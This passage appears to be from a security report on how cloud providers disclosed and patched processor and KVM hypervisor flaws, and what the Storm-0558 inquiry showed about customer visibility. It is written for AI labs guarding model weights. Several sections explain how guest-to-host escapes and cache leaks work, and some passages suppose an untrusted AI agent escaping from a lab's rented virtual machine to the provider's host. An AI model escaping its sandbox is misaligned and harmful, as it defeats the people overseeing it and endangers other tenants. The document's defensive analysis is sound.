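Other providers had less time than they expected. According to Wiz, AMD released its Zenbleed patches before the agreed date, which led Ormandy to publish early and probably surprised AMD's partners. Google's *Downfall and Zenbleed* (2023) says the company had worked with industry partners to make them aware of both flaws and agree on disclosure dates. So AWS and Microsoft may well have known about Zenbleed beforehand, but they couldn't have planned for its publication on 24 July.

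Google's advantage is less clear for Downfall. CyberScoop lists Moghimi as affiliated with both Google and the University of California, San Diego, so Google may not have known about the flaw for the whole year. Researchers outside Google found Inception, and Google still had its fixes in place on the day of disclosure. Employing the discoverer helps, but the large clouds can evidently prepare without doing so.

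Even a fully deployed fix covers only the attacks that engineers knew about when they wrote it. In August 2025, for example, Google announced further fixes for L1 Terminal Fault, which it had first mitigated in 2018.

### Fixes still under way

AWS hadn't finished its Zenbleed fixes when the flaw became public. According to Wiz, AWS first promised a patch after testing, then changed its bulletin to say it had patched every host. The surviving version has a single date, 28 July, and omits the earlier wording. A lab that wants to know how long its provider took should therefore save a dated copy of each bulletin on the first day and check it for changes.

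Two of the four machine families on AWS's list, G4ad and G5, have GPUs. AWS doesn't live-migrate GPU machines and didn't ask their tenants to do anything, so it presumably loaded the microcode while the guests were running. If so, some processor flaws can be fixed on GPU hosts within days without stopping a training job.

Google's Downfall bulletin listed five exceptions, products that were still waiting for updates from partners, including Google Cloud VMware Engine and the Bare Metal Solution. Google expected to patch VMware Engine over "the next several weeks", and argued that the delay added no risk because each server has only one customer. On 4 June 2024, 301 days after disclosure, Google added a note that two of the other products, Google Distributed Cloud Hosted and Google Distributed Cloud Edge, now had the fix. The bulletin contains no notice that the remaining three were patched.

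Most Azure customers received the Downfall update in the background, but those who had used custom maintenance settings to suspend updates still had to apply it. A lab that had postponed maintenance to protect a training run could have been in this group, with its hosts still vulnerable six days after disclosure.

Microsoft notified these customers privately through Service Health, a page in Azure's customer portal. Azure's customers can therefore learn more than the public record shows, and a lab should make sure that somebody reads those notices. But specific answers can be hard to get, as the exchange with Hoyer shows. He had asked when Azure's machines with SGX, an Intel feature that shields part of a program's memory from the host, would get new firmware, and where he could find out about planned updates. The reply described the rollout in general and gave no date for the SGX machines.

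Azure's standing advice, *Guidance for mitigating silicon based micro-architectural and speculative execution side-channel vulnerabilities*, is broader still. It states that Microsoft has deployed mitigations across all its cloud services and that customers on the same infrastructure can't use these flaws to attack each other. It gives no dates for individual flaws. In a copy from May 2024, the list of flaws ended in 2022, so it didn't include Zenbleed, Downfall or Inception.

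### What the bulletins leave out

A lab estimating its exposure window would want to know when its provider started and finished patching, and what share of hosts it had patched on the day of disclosure. The 2023 notices included none of this information. For Spectre and Meltdown, AWS had given a rough share of unpatched hosts and a finishing time.

The notices also cite no outside confirmation, and tenants can do little to check for themselves that hosts are patched. Wiz explained how to look up the microcode version from inside a Linux guest, but that number is unreliable. Running the published demonstration code would be a better test. In *Mitigation of CVE-2023-20593 (Zenbleed)* (2023), the small Swiss provider cloudscale.ch describes doing this and confirming that its own hosts were vulnerable. A tenant could in principle do the same within its own virtual machine, because Zenbleed also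 leaks data between a single customer's programs. If the code leaked data, the tenant would know that the host was unpatched. A failure to leak data would be weaker evidence that the host was patched, and either result would apply only to that host at that moment.

Some smaller providers were more candid about the risk. The hosting company Fly.io told customers in *Downfall Announcement* that it had updated its fleet about two hours after the flaw became public. It acknowledged "a window of exposure" in which a malicious program on the same hardware could have seen fragments of a customer's memory, and said the same had been true of Zenbleed. Its two-hour delay was shorter than AWS's delay of up to four days for Zenbleed, but Fly.io didn't have Nitro's separation of cores to protect customers in the meantime. A lab that chose the provider with the most reassuring bulletin would penalise Fly.io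 for disclosing more.

Akamai's advice went furthest. Its *Information on AMD Zenbleed* reported no evidence that anybody had exploited its systems, but suggested that customers on affected hosts might want to replace secrets such as private keys. This was sensible. An attack needs no special privileges or system calls, and Ormandy knew of no reliable way to detect one, so a lack of evidence is only weak reassurance with this kind of flaw.

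When AWS and Google wrote that customers needed to take no action, they meant that customers had nothing to install. A lab whose keys had been on a vulnerable shared host still had to decide whether to replace them. Replacing keys takes little effort relative to the value of the weights they protect, so it would usually be worthwhile if another customer could have run code on the same core.

### Bulletins since 2023

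Later bulletins have been more informative in some respects. For Reptar, the Intel flaw that Google's engineers found, AWS's *CVE-2023-23583* (2023) lists 17 affected machine families, including Trn1, which has Amazon's own chips for training AI models. AWS had applied the microcode to all its affected machines by the day of disclosure, but recommended that bare-metal customers reboot or install the latest microcode themselves. A lab on bare metal that read only the words "no customer action is required" would have missed that recommendation.

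Starting in November 2023, several of Google's processor bulletins also state that nobody has found evidence of exploitation or reported any to Google. These statements are useful, but again, they can't rule out attacks that leave no trace.

An August 2025 notice in the Compute Engine edition of Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* is particularly relevant to AI labs because it lists the A3, A3 Ultra and A4 GPU machines among those with an Intel flaw that lets an unprivileged program crash the host. Google planned to install the fix during ordinary maintenance. Its large GPU machines get 90 days' notice of maintenance, so a tenant notified on the day of the bulletin could have waited until 10 November for the fix unless it chose to start early. Google has not added a completion date. The delay may have been reasonable, since the flaw could stop a training job but not expose model weights,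 but tenants had to estimate the wait from a separate maintenance policy.

The clearest of these notices, from June 2026, concerns an Arm flaw. Google names the affected machine types, including the A4X GPU machines, and says it had already protected guests from each other and the hypervisor from guests. Tenants still had to update their own operating systems to protect programs inside a guest.

The improvement hasn't been consistent, even within one company. A month earlier, on 12 May 2026, Google published a notice on CVE-2025-54518, another flaw in AMD's Zen 2 processors. The flaw can corrupt a cache of decoded instructions and might let an attacker cross a security boundary or read data without permission. Google rated it "High" and wrote that it had deployed fixes across its infrastructure. Google named the processor generation, which it hadn't done for Zenbleed, but not the affected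 machine types. It gave no dates for the rollout and didn't mention exploitation, performance or whether tenants should update their guests. Google's main list of bulletins refers readers to the Compute Engine edition for more information, but that edition repeats the same description.

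## KVM escape flaws and how fast clouds patched them

The processor flaws of 2023 could leak fragments of other customers' data, but a flaw in the hypervisor can give an attacker control of the whole host. In 2026 the security researcher Hyunwoo Kim disclosed three such flaws in KVM. Linux developers write their fixes in public, so anyone can compare the date each fix appeared with the date a provider said its hosts were safe.

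### Two earlier escapes

VENOM, disclosed in May 2015, was a flaw in the part of QEMU that imitates a floppy disk drive. It could let a guest break out to the host. AWS told customers only that their data and machines were not at risk. That may well have been true, but AWS didn't say whether it had removed the faulty code, contained it or patched it early.

The flaw that Wilhelm described in 2021, CVE-2021-29657, was in KVM itself. To his knowledge, his was the first public account of a KVM escape that didn't rely on a bug in an outside program such as QEMU. Developers fixed the flaw at the end of March 2021. The case showed that such escapes were possible, but few providers ran a kernel new enough to contain the flaw, so it is weak evidence of how quickly clouds patch.

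### The three flaws of 2026

| Flaw | Hosts affected | In the code since | What the attacker needs | What Kim demonstrated publicly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITScape (CVE-2026-46316) | Arm | April 2024 | A guest on the host | Commands on the host with full privileges |
| Januscape (CVE-2026-53359) | Intel and AMD | August 2010 | Control of a guest's kernel, and nested virtualization | A crash of the host |
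| Zapscape (CVE-2026-64561) | AMD, and Intel in some configurations | July 2020 | Control of a guest's kernel, and nested virtualization | Commands on the host with full privileges |

The ITScape flaw is in KVM's emulation of an Arm interrupt controller. It is a race condition, an error that occurs when two operations happen in an unlucky order. In *ITScape*, Kim describes his work as, to the best of public knowledge, the first public research on an escape from KVM on Arm. Some of the newest GPU servers, including Google's A4X machines, have Arm processors, so the flaw may matter for training clusters as well as small web servers.

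Januscape and Zapscape are both flaws in KVM's shadow paging code. A processor normally translates a guest's memory addresses into the host's using one set of tables that the guest maintains and another that the hypervisor maintains. Nested virtualization adds a third set, for the guest inside the guest, and the hardware can't follow all three. KVM therefore has to combine some of the tables in software and track which combined tables are still in use. Both flaws are use-after-free errors, in which KVM frees a piece of memory but keeps using it. If the memory holds something else by then, KVM corrupts it.

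With Januscape, the host's kernel usually detects the damage and shuts down, according to The Hacker News (2026). The crash also stops every other customer's virtual machine on the server. Kim said he also had an unreleased exploit that took full control of the host, and Google paid $250,000 for it under its KVM bounty programme, as Ars Technica's *Google pays $250K for Linux vulnerability allowing guest VM escapes* (2026) reported.

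In *Zapscape*, Kim published a demonstration that runs on an emulated AMD processor. He wrote that an attacker would have to adapt it for a real cloud, and that this "is not a difficult task". Because the flaw is in KVM and not QEMU, he thought it could also threaten large cloud providers that have written their own virtualization software.

Severity ratings were a poor guide to these flaws. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-64561* says Zapscape could lead to instability or denial of service but doesn't mention an escape. Published scores for Januscape ranged from 7.8 to 9.3 out of 10, partly because the scorers used different versions of the scale.

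### Which tenants were at risk

An attacker needs nested virtualization to exploit Januscape or Zapscape from a guest, but the victim doesn't have to use it. Google Cloud warned that Januscape potentially exposed any virtual machine, nested or not, on an Intel server that supported nested virtualization. A lab that had switched nesting off for its own machines was therefore still at risk if another customer on the same server had switched it on. Arnold (2026), in *Januscape vulnerability CVE-2026-53359 mitigations available*, told Ubuntu users that tenants of a cloud that doesn't allow nested virtualization at all weren't affected.

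When a training virtual machine fills a whole server, the danger comes from an intruder or an AI agent inside it. The lab has some control over this risk. An agent without administrator rights would first need a second flaw to take over the guest's kernel, and an agent can't reach the faulty code from a virtual machine that has no access to nested virtualization.

Unfortunately, labs have a good reason to want nested virtualization. A container is a weak boundary for an untrusted agent, and the obvious improvement is to run each agent in a small virtual machine inside the rented one, which requires nesting. This improves security because the agent has to escape from the lab's own hypervisor before it can attack the provider's, but it also exposes more of the provider's code and gives the lab a hypervisor that it must patch itself. In its notices on both flaws, Google told customers who run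 their own hypervisors to update them. Such a lab can also turn off further nesting inside the small virtual machines.

### From public fix to Google's bulletin

Developers merged the Januscape fix into the main Linux kernel on 19 June. Kim must have reported the flaw privately before then, but the exact date is unclear. According to Paganini (2026), in *Januscape*, Kim dated the fix to 16 June, so he had reported the flaw by that day. The CVE number dates from 9 June, which is weak evidence of an earlier report because kernel developers may reserve numbers in batches before they need them.

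The next steps were slower. Openwall (2026), which runs a private mailing list for Linux distributors, recorded that the list received the details on 1 July under a five-day embargo. The fix reached the stable kernels, the versions that most users run, on 4 July. Kim published his account on 6 July, and Google issued its bulletin the same day. Zapscape followed a similar path a month later:

| Step | Januscape | Zapscape |
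|---|---|---|
| Private report | By 16 June | 11 July |
| Fix in the main kernel | 19 June | 21 July |
| Linux distributors told | 1 July | 1 August |
| Public disclosure | 6 July | 6 August |
| Google's bulletin | 6 July | 7 August |
| Google's stated position | "Is deploying" hotpatches | Had mitigated all affected hosts |
| Days from public fix to bulletin | 17 | 17 |

The embargo on Januscape began 12 days after the corrected code became public. It covered only Kim's explanation and demonstration, whereas a Xen embargo keeps the patch itself secret.

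The public fix for this flaw revealed a good deal about its relevance to security, though Openwall notes that such fixes often reveal little or nothing. The description in CIRCL's *CVE-2026-53359 (GCVE-0-2026-53359)* (2026), which appears to repeat the developers' summary of the change, identifies the problem as a use-after-free and states that an earlier fix had left a similar hole. An attacker watching KVM's code for such phrases would have had a strong lead on 19 June.

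Another of Kim's discoveries shows that people do watch public kernel fixes for flaws to exploit. In spring 2026 he found Dirty Frag, a flaw that lets an ordinary Linux user take over a machine. He reported it on 30 April, and The Record quotes him as saying that "an unrelated third party" published an exploit on 7 May. The third party apparently worked from a fix in the public kernel, which would mean that writing the exploit took a week at most. The distributors' embargo on Dirty Frag was meant to last five days but ended after four hours. A reliable escape from a virtual machine is probably harder to build than a Dirty Frag exploit, but working from a public fix would work there too.

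### What the 17 days prove

The 17 days are the time between two public events and do not measure how long any host was exposed. That depends on when Google patched the host and how quickly an attacker could turn the public fix into an exploit.

If the attacker needed a week, a host that Google patched on 6 July, the day of the bulletin and 17 days after the fix, was exposed for 10 days. A host patched on 25 June, six days after the fix, was never exposed to this attacker. If the attacker needed three weeks, the host patched on 6 July was also safe, because it was patched four days before the attacker was ready.

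Google could have patched some hosts well before 6 July, or even before 19 June, since a provider with its own kernel engineers doesn't have to wait for a public release. But the words "is deploying" suggest that some hosts were still unpatched when Kim's demonstration came out. Those hosts would have gone at least 17 days without a fix that was already public. Google hadn't added a completion date to the bulletin by 24 August, 49 days after 6 July, so the bulletin doesn't show how long the last hosts went unpatched.

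It isn't quite certain that the work was unfinished, because the same bulletin later says that live patching and monitoring "have been implemented globally". This could mean that every host had the fix, or only that Google could deliver it everywhere. A lab with machines on Google Cloud that week couldn't tell which was true, so it couldn't know whether a stranger with a rented virtual machine could crash its server.

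None of this covers an attacker who found the flaw independently, and Januscape had been in the kernel for almost 16 years. Google said it had seen no evidence of exploitation against customers and was monitoring hosts for attempts. That is more convincing than similar statements about processor leaks like Zenbleed, which leave no reliable trace. Failed attempts at Januscape tend to crash the host, and a provider would normally investigate a series of unexplained crashes. But an attacker who succeeded would control the host and might be able to erase the traces.

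### Zapscape and the value of a finished patch

Google's Zapscape bulletin is much more useful to a tenant. It says Google had mitigated all the affected hosts by live patching, without downtime or reboots. Every affected host was therefore fixed within 17 days of the public code change and within 27 days of Kim's private report. Someone who first learned of the flaw from Kim's demonstration had at most a day to adapt it.

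It is unclear from the bulletins whether Google patched Zapscape faster than Januscape. If it finished work on Januscape on 7 July, the day after the Januscape bulletin, that patch took 18 days, and the Zapscape patch took up to 17. Google may have published the Zapscape bulletin at a later point in the same process. A provider could remove this uncertainty by adding the completion date to its first notice when the work is finished.

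The bulletins also differ on which machines were at risk. The Januscape bulletin mentions only Intel servers, although the flaw also affects AMD processors, while the Zapscape bulletin mentions both. This may be because Google did not offer nested virtualization on its AMD machines, but then it is unclear why Zapscape affected them. Google rated Januscape's severity "High" and Zapscape's "None", though it acknowledged that Zapscape could lead to an escape. The "None" rating may reflect the risk that remained after patching.

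How a cloud provider applies a fix matters to labs as much as how quickly it does so, because a fix that needs a reboot would stop their GPU machines. The Januscape bulletin covers "all managed Compute Engine host servers", which should include those with GPUs. If so, Google fixed serious flaws in the hypervisor running training jobs within weeks, without interrupting them.

Google's main list of bulletins had no entry for ITScape as of 7 August. Google's version of KVM may lack the faulty code, or Google may have patched it without publishing a notice. A customer with Arm machines would have to ask Google to find out.

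### When the provider waits for a supplier

Google can write its own patches for KVM, but not for VMware's ESXi, which it runs for VMware Engine customers. On 29 July, Google published a notice about several flaws in ESXi and its management software, rated "Critical", and said it was applying patches from Broadcom, which owns VMware. It said the same in a second notice on 31 July. There was no known workaround, and Google advised customers to watch their workloads for unusual activity.

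Within ten days, Google reported unfinished patching on one hypervisor and finished patching on another, so a statement about how fast it patches has to specify the product. Unlike the KVM bulletins, the VMware notices give the version number a patched system should have, 8.0 U3k. A customer who can see the ESXi version on its hosts can therefore check whether the patching is done.

### Providers without hotpatches

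Smaller clouds mostly take their kernels from a Linux distributor, so they can't start patching until the distributor has finished its fix. On 6 July, when Kim published the Januscape demonstration, Debian had fixed its newer versions but not two older ones, and most of SUSE's updates were still in testing. On 11 July, 22 days after the public fix, Arnold's post for Ubuntu listed every supported release, from 14.04 to 26.04, as "Fix pending".

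The distributors were no quicker to patch Zapscape. The Hacker News (2026) reported that three Debian releases were still vulnerable on 6 August, the day Kim published a full exploit.

An operator without a patch could turn off nested virtualization. This blocks the attack from guests but breaks any customer workloads that rely on the feature. Ubuntu's instructions also require the operator to stop every virtual machine on the host first, which interrupts tenants.

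Cozystack, open-source software for building a small cloud, runs tenants' machines as KVM guests on Talos Linux hosts. Its *Security Advisory — CVE-2026-53359 ("Januscape")* (2026) warned that every current version of Talos had a vulnerable kernel and that operators needed to act at once. The only remedy that day was to disable nested virtualization through a setting the kernel reads at startup. A later notice, *Fixing CVE-2026-53359 (Januscape) and CVE-2026-46113 on Talos Linux* (2026), announced a patched version and told operators to undo the first change and upgrade. An operator who followed both notices would have rebooted each host twice because of Januscape.

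Other hosts made less specific promises. The University of Michigan's *Januscape Linux flaw* told users that machines on the university's server-hosting service would be patched "as soon as possible" but gave no date.

A small GPU cloud that can patch its servers only by rebooting them must either stop training jobs or leave the flaw in place longer. Before signing a contract, a lab should find out whether the provider can patch a running kernel and whether any customer on the provider's servers can use nested virtualization.

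### Clouds with no notice to compare

A search found no statements from AWS, Oracle or the specialist GPU clouds about the three flaws. These providers may have published notices that the search missed, so the results don't show whether they patched. The search also found no statement from Azure, but Azure's hosts run Hyper-V, so a flaw in KVM shouldn't affect them.

Kim named AWS and Google Cloud as services that Januscape could threaten, according to Linux Pro Magazine's *New Linux Flaw Lets Attackers Escape VMs*. But AWS's design papers don't make clear whether the Nitro hypervisor kept KVM's shadow paging code.

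Amazon studies that code, and two of its engineers found an earlier use-after-free there by fuzzing, which means feeding a program large numbers of unusual inputs until something breaks. Roy (2026) writes in *KVM shadow EPT stale rmap use-after-free* that a guest with nested virtualization could use the flaw to corrupt the host kernel's memory, which might help it escape. The engineers reported the flaw on 4 March, and the final patches were ready two days later. Distributors heard about the flaw on 10 March, and the patches became public on 29 March.

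In this case the fix stayed private until disclosure, as it would have under Xen's rules, so the Linux developers can evidently work that way when they choose. Amazon had a finished patch 23 days before the public did. A maintainer at Google received a copy of the first report, so at least one person there knew just as early. If either company used that time to patch its hosts, its customers were protected from this flaw by the time the fix became public, sooner than those of any provider that had to wait. Roy's announcement records who found the flaw and when, but not what either company did with its own servers.

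## What the Storm-0558 inquiry found about customer visibility

In May and June 2023, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government read the email of senior American officials on Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud email service. The group, then known as Storm-0558 (Microsoft renamed it Antique Typhoon in 2024), used a stolen signing key rather than a hypervisor flaw. The case is relevant here because a US government board investigated it for about seven months and reported how much of the failure Microsoft's customers had been able to see.

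### How the attackers read the mail

When someone signs in to a cloud service, the provider issues a token that the service accepts in place of a password. The provider signs each token with a secret key so that the service can recognise a genuine one. Anyone with a copy of that key can forge tokens for other people's accounts.

According to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), the stolen key dated from 2016 and should have worked only for consumer accounts. Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021. But the company replaced these keys by hand, and it stopped replacing them altogether that year after a major outage linked to the manual process. It had no automatic alert for old keys that were still valid.

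A second mistake let the key open government and business accounts. Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) explains that the company's code library checked a token's signature but not whether the key was the right kind for the account. The mail system's developers assumed it checked both, so the attackers could get into essentially any Exchange Online mailbox.

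The attackers were selective, perhaps to avoid detection. They broke into 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts, at least 391 of them in the United States. The victims included the Commerce Secretary and the US ambassador to China. The attackers downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

Microsoft revoked the key on 24 June and had fixed the faulty check by 3 July, 17 days after the State Department reported the intrusion. Only Microsoft could make that fix, just as only a cloud provider can patch its hosts. Microsoft first described the intrusion publicly on 11 July.

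### The log that cost extra

The State Department discovered the intrusion before Microsoft did, using a log called MailItemsAccessed that records access to mailboxes. Microsoft supplied the log only with a premium licence, which few if any of the other victims had bought.

To detect the intrusion, the State Department relied on experienced analysts as well as the log it had bought. The analysts had dealt with odd mailbox activity for three years and had written their own alert, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", to flag unusual access. The alert had raised false alarms before, and the activity it flagged on 16 June could have been normal, but they investigated and contacted Microsoft that day, 32 days after the earliest known access. The attackers may have started earlier without it showing in the logs, because Microsoft's standard practice was to keep them for only 30 days.

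The Commerce Department didn't have the premium licence. Microsoft told it on 23 June that the attackers had got in on 21 June, but logs Microsoft supplied later showed access on 6 June. Microsoft turned on the premium log for Commerce, but this recorded only new activity, so Commerce had to investigate the earlier period using the portions of Microsoft's own logs that the company chose to share.

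British victims had the same problem, so the UK's National Cyber Security Centre struggled to verify what Microsoft told it about earlier activity. The centre also spent two days collecting victims' devices on Microsoft's initial advice, to test a theory that turned out to be wrong.

CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, later recreated part of the attack. It concluded that the attackers could not have avoided leaving entries in the MailItemsAccessed log. Any victim that had paid for the log and analysed it well could, in principle, have detected the intrusion.

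### How long Microsoft left a wrong explanation in place

Microsoft never established how the attackers got the key. Its public account of the theft changed slowly:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June 2023 | Microsoft is confident that somebody stole the key, and goes on to draw up 46 hypotheses |
| 6 September 2023 | Microsoft says the key most probably leaked through a crash dump |
| November 2023 | Microsoft tells the Board that this account is inaccurate |
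| 5 March 2024 | Microsoft tells the Board it will publish an update "in the near future" |
| 12 March 2024 | Microsoft publishes the correction |

A crash dump is a copy of a program's memory, saved when the program fails. In its September post, Microsoft said that a dump containing the key had ended up on its corporate network, where the attackers could reach it through an engineer's account they had taken over in 2021. Microsoft realised soon afterwards that it had never found a dump containing the key, but it did not correct the post until 188 days after publishing it.

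Microsoft told the Board that the errors were "not material". The Board disagreed, because customers who believe the provider has found the cause will also tend to believe it has fixed the problem. The Board's objection is convincing, because if Microsoft doesn't know how the key got out, it can't rule out another key getting out the same way.

In its correction, Microsoft still gives as its leading hypothesis that the key leaked through operational errors. The company has no logs showing the theft because it hadn't kept them long enough. The Board also considered it unresolved whether the attackers had taken other keys.

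This is one case at one company, but it is a good reason to be careful with security bulletins. Microsoft left a statement online for months after it knew the statement was wrong, and its customers had no way to find out. A tenant who reads that a hypervisor fix has been "already applied" depends just as much on the provider to correct any mistake.

### What the Board concluded and recommended

The Board concluded, partly by comparing Microsoft with other providers, that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate". Google, for example, records many of the credentials it issues in a database, so it can reject one that it never issued. Microsoft had no such check on the forged tokens. Microsoft had also let an engineer from a newly acquired company connect a compromised device to its corporate network. In January 2024, during the Board's review, Microsoft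 disclosed that a different group, linked to Russian intelligence, had read the corporate email of executives and other staff.

The Board wanted Microsoft's chief executive and directors to publish a plan for security reforms with specific dates. It also suggested that Microsoft put off new cloud features until it had made substantial improvements.

Several of its 25 recommendations concern what customers can see:

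- Providers should log all access to customers' business data, including their own access. They should give customers these logs at no extra cost and keep them for at least six months.
- They should say what they don't know about an incident as well as what they do, and promptly correct significant mistakes.
- They should publish a CVE number for every flaw, even when customers have nothing to install.
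- They should make warnings to victims easy to recognise and check that the victims have received them.

The last recommendation came from victims' experiences. Congressman Don Bacon received an email prompting him to change his password and thought it might be fraudulent, so he changed the password without using the link. He learned that somebody had broken into his account only a month later, from the FBI. Other victims took Microsoft's messages for spam. A contract that obliges a provider to warn its customers does not help those who delete the warning.

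For a lab that rents virtual machines, the CVE recommendation matters most. The Board noted that providers don't always disclose flaws they can fix themselves, which makes it hard for customers to judge the risk of relying on them. If providers followed the recommendation, a lab could see how often AWS had fixed flaws in its Nitro hypervisor, or Google in its private device emulator. The lab still wouldn't know when a fix reached the hosts running its virtual machines, because a CVE record describes the flaw, not the provider's rollout of the fix.

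### Microsoft's response

In the weeks after the intrusion, Microsoft replaced its other signing keys, issued the new ones from systems it considered safer, and improved its monitoring. It later released libraries that automatically check whether a key is the right type for an account, and it now prohibits staff from moving crash dumps out of the production environment. Microsoft announced a company-wide security programme, the Secure Future Initiative, in November 2023, four months before the Board finished its review. The Board wrote that Microsoft had charged for detailed logging "until recently", so the company had evidently begun to change that policy too.

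Microsoft cooperated fully with the inquiry, according to the Board, but was less open publicly about the key. In its March 2024 correction, Microsoft told customers they needed to take no further action, much as cloud providers do in bulletins after a processor flaw. But a customer might reasonably have wanted to reassess how much it trusted Microsoft with its most sensitive mail.

Soon after the Board's report came out, Rob Joyce, who represented the National Security Agency on the Board, wrote in *Cyber Safety Review Board* (Joyce, 2024) that he had seen "significant effort" by Microsoft to replace outdated technology and improve basic security. He was well informed, but this was a personal impression from April 2024, when the Secure Future Initiative was five months old, so customers can't use it to judge how the reforms stand today.

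The Board had asked for a firmer measure, in which CISA would check every year which security practices the major providers had adopted and publish the results, including any refusal to answer.

Microsoft can give specific explanations for failures that customers notice. In November 2026, its email service was disrupted for most of a day. Hanson (2026), in *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant*, reports that Microsoft preliminarily attributed the outage to a defect introduced in July, combined with a surge of traffic and the loss of nearly 14 per cent of capacity. At worst, more than 80 per cent of the servers stopped responding. Customers have no particular reason to demand an explanation for a late hypervisor patch, because the delay causes no visible failure.

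### Could a log reveal an attack on the host?

State Department analysts detected the use of the stolen key, but not its theft. The attackers couldn't avoid the log because they could misuse the email service but didn't control it.

A guest-to-host escape is much harder for a tenant to detect, because an intruder on the host can read a guest's memory without the guest recording anything. The host may keep its own records, but the intruder might be able to alter them, and the provider doesn't normally share them with tenants. AWS's Nitro cards may raise an alarm, but it goes to AWS rather than the tenant.

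The Board's logging standard probably wouldn't close this gap. The Board was examining email and identity systems and never discussed hypervisors, although "all access" to customer data, read literally, might include an administrator dumping a guest's memory. The Board separately recommended that providers keep better forensic records for any system that could expose a whole environment. That could reasonably cover hypervisor hosts, but the provider would hold the records.

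A lab can still use the State Department's method on services that an intruder could open with its stolen credentials. If an intruder takes a storage password from the memory of a small orchestration machine and uses it to download an encrypted copy of the weights, the storage service's log may show an unfamiliar address or an unusually large download. The lab could also leave a decoy password on the machine and set an alert for any attempt to use it, since no legitimate program would use it.

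This monitoring can miss an intruder who copies the weights directly from memory, because there may be no later login to detect. It can also miss one who uses the password from the lab's own machine, because the access may look normal. Somebody also has to read the alerts, and the Board heard that few organisations reviewed MailItemsAccessed logs in detail.

The lab would also need to keep its logs for longer than the Board's six-month minimum. Spectre, Meltdown and Downfall each stayed secret for more than six months, so a lab with six months of logs could not have checked, on the day of disclosure, whether anyone had misused its credentials early in the embargo. The Board recommended that providers keep records of access to signing keys for at least two years after a key expires.

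### What an inquiry can establish

The Board learned things that no customer could have discovered alone, such as Microsoft's private admission in November 2023 that its account was wrong. It interviewed 20 organisations, including AWS, Google and Oracle, so it could compare Microsoft's controls with those of its competitors. Herr (2024), in testimony to the Senate Homeland Security Committee, argued that private companies can't investigate breaches impartially. A breached company has to protect its reputation and limit its legal exposure, and a firm hired to investigate has to consider its other clients.

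Outsiders can't check everything in the Board's report, however. Many of its footnotes refer to private meetings with Microsoft, and many others contain only the word "Anonymized". The Board also had no power to compel evidence. When it asked whether Microsoft would update the September post, the company replied that describing its deliberations would reveal privileged legal advice.

Inquiries also happen only after somebody notices an incident. Without the State Department's alert, the Board might have had nothing to review. If a provider patches an escape flaw three weeks late and an attacker uses it without leaving a trace, nobody will ask for an investigation. The lack of a public inquiry into hypervisor patching is therefore weak evidence that providers do it well.

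### Who could hold the next inquiry

President Biden ordered the Board's creation in 2021, and its first members took their seats in February 2022. It was loosely modelled on the agency that investigates plane crashes (Greene, 2025, *What's Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?*). It completed three reviews, the last of them on Microsoft.

On 20 January 2025, the first day of President Trump's second term, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the Board. The Record's *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB* quotes a memo that gave "eliminating the misuse of resources" as a reason. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the Board had been investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese-backed group that had hacked nine American telecommunications companies. The dismissals ended that review.

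Government Executive's *Senators urge DHS to reinstate disbanded cyber review board* (2025) reports that four Democratic senators asked the department to revive the Board. Andrew Garbarino, the Republican who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, wanted its structure reviewed first because he saw no mechanism to prevent conflicts of interest. His concern is reasonable for a board that includes people from industry, although none of the 12 members who took part in the Microsoft review worked for a large cloud provider.

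In late November 2026 the Board still had no members, and Congress had two proposals for a successor. *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes one from Senator Ed Markey, which would set up an independent five-member board that could subpoena witnesses. The new board would investigate attacks by AI agents that affect federal systems or critical infrastructure, as well as near misses and systemic weaknesses. It would also have to publish its findings, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe*.

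An AI agent's escape from a rented virtual machine could fall within that remit if the agent reached such systems or nearly did. A slow patch that led to no known attack might qualify only as a systemic weakness.

The other proposal is the bipartisan ROOT CAUSE Act, introduced on 17 November, which would put an investigations board inside CISA. CISA may struggle to support the board. IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left* reports that the agency lost about a third of its staff after Trump returned to office and is now trying to rebuild.

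Both bills were in committee when Hanson wrote, and both will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them by 3 January 2027. Until there is a new board, congressional committees can send letters and hold hearings, as they did after Spectre and Meltdown, and some regulators have powers over cloud providers. But a lab harmed by a late patch would probably have to rely on the provider's account of what went wrong.

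## Research attacks on Google Cloud and AWS hosts

Researchers sometimes attack a cloud's production hosts with the provider's permission and publish the results, which gives tenants some evidence that doesn't come from the provider. In 2025 a team from Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam and the University of Birmingham rented machines from Google Cloud and AWS and tried to read other guests' memory. The attack relied mainly on a processor flaw that both companies had announced protections against in 2018. The team obtained another guest's secret key on Google Cloud, but only data about the host on AWS.

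### Two old flaws combined

*Rain*, a paper by Hertogh, Quakkelaar and colleagues at the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, presents the L1TF Reloaded attack. The attack builds on L1 Terminal Fault (L1TF), a flaw in Intel server processors up to the Skylake generation. L1TF lets a guest read any location it chooses in the host's physical memory, provided that the data is in the L1 data cache of the guest's own core.

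Newer processors fix the flaw in hardware. On older ones, the only complete software fix is to switch off a memory feature that virtual machines need for speed. Providers instead try to keep secrets out of the cache while a guest runs. They clear it before handing the core back to a guest, and they don't let two customers' guests use one core at the same time.

These measures leave a gap, because a core can run two threads at once. If the hypervisor runs on one thread while a hostile guest runs on the other, the guest can read whatever the hypervisor has just used. A provider could close the gap by idling the second thread whenever the hypervisor runs, but this slows the machine a lot. The Linux documentation described the danger as "debatable", since a hypervisor doesn't normally handle other customers' secrets.

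The team made the hypervisor load the data into the cache by using a weak form of Spectre variant 1, in which the processor looks up an entry in a table before it has finished checking that the entry is within range. A full attack uses a second piece of code to reveal what the processor fetched. Without that code, the data stays in the cache, so developers had considered the pattern fairly harmless. However, L1TF can read the cache. The pattern is also extremely common. Google tried to remove it from KVM in 2020, but the team found a usable example within a few hours of reading the code.

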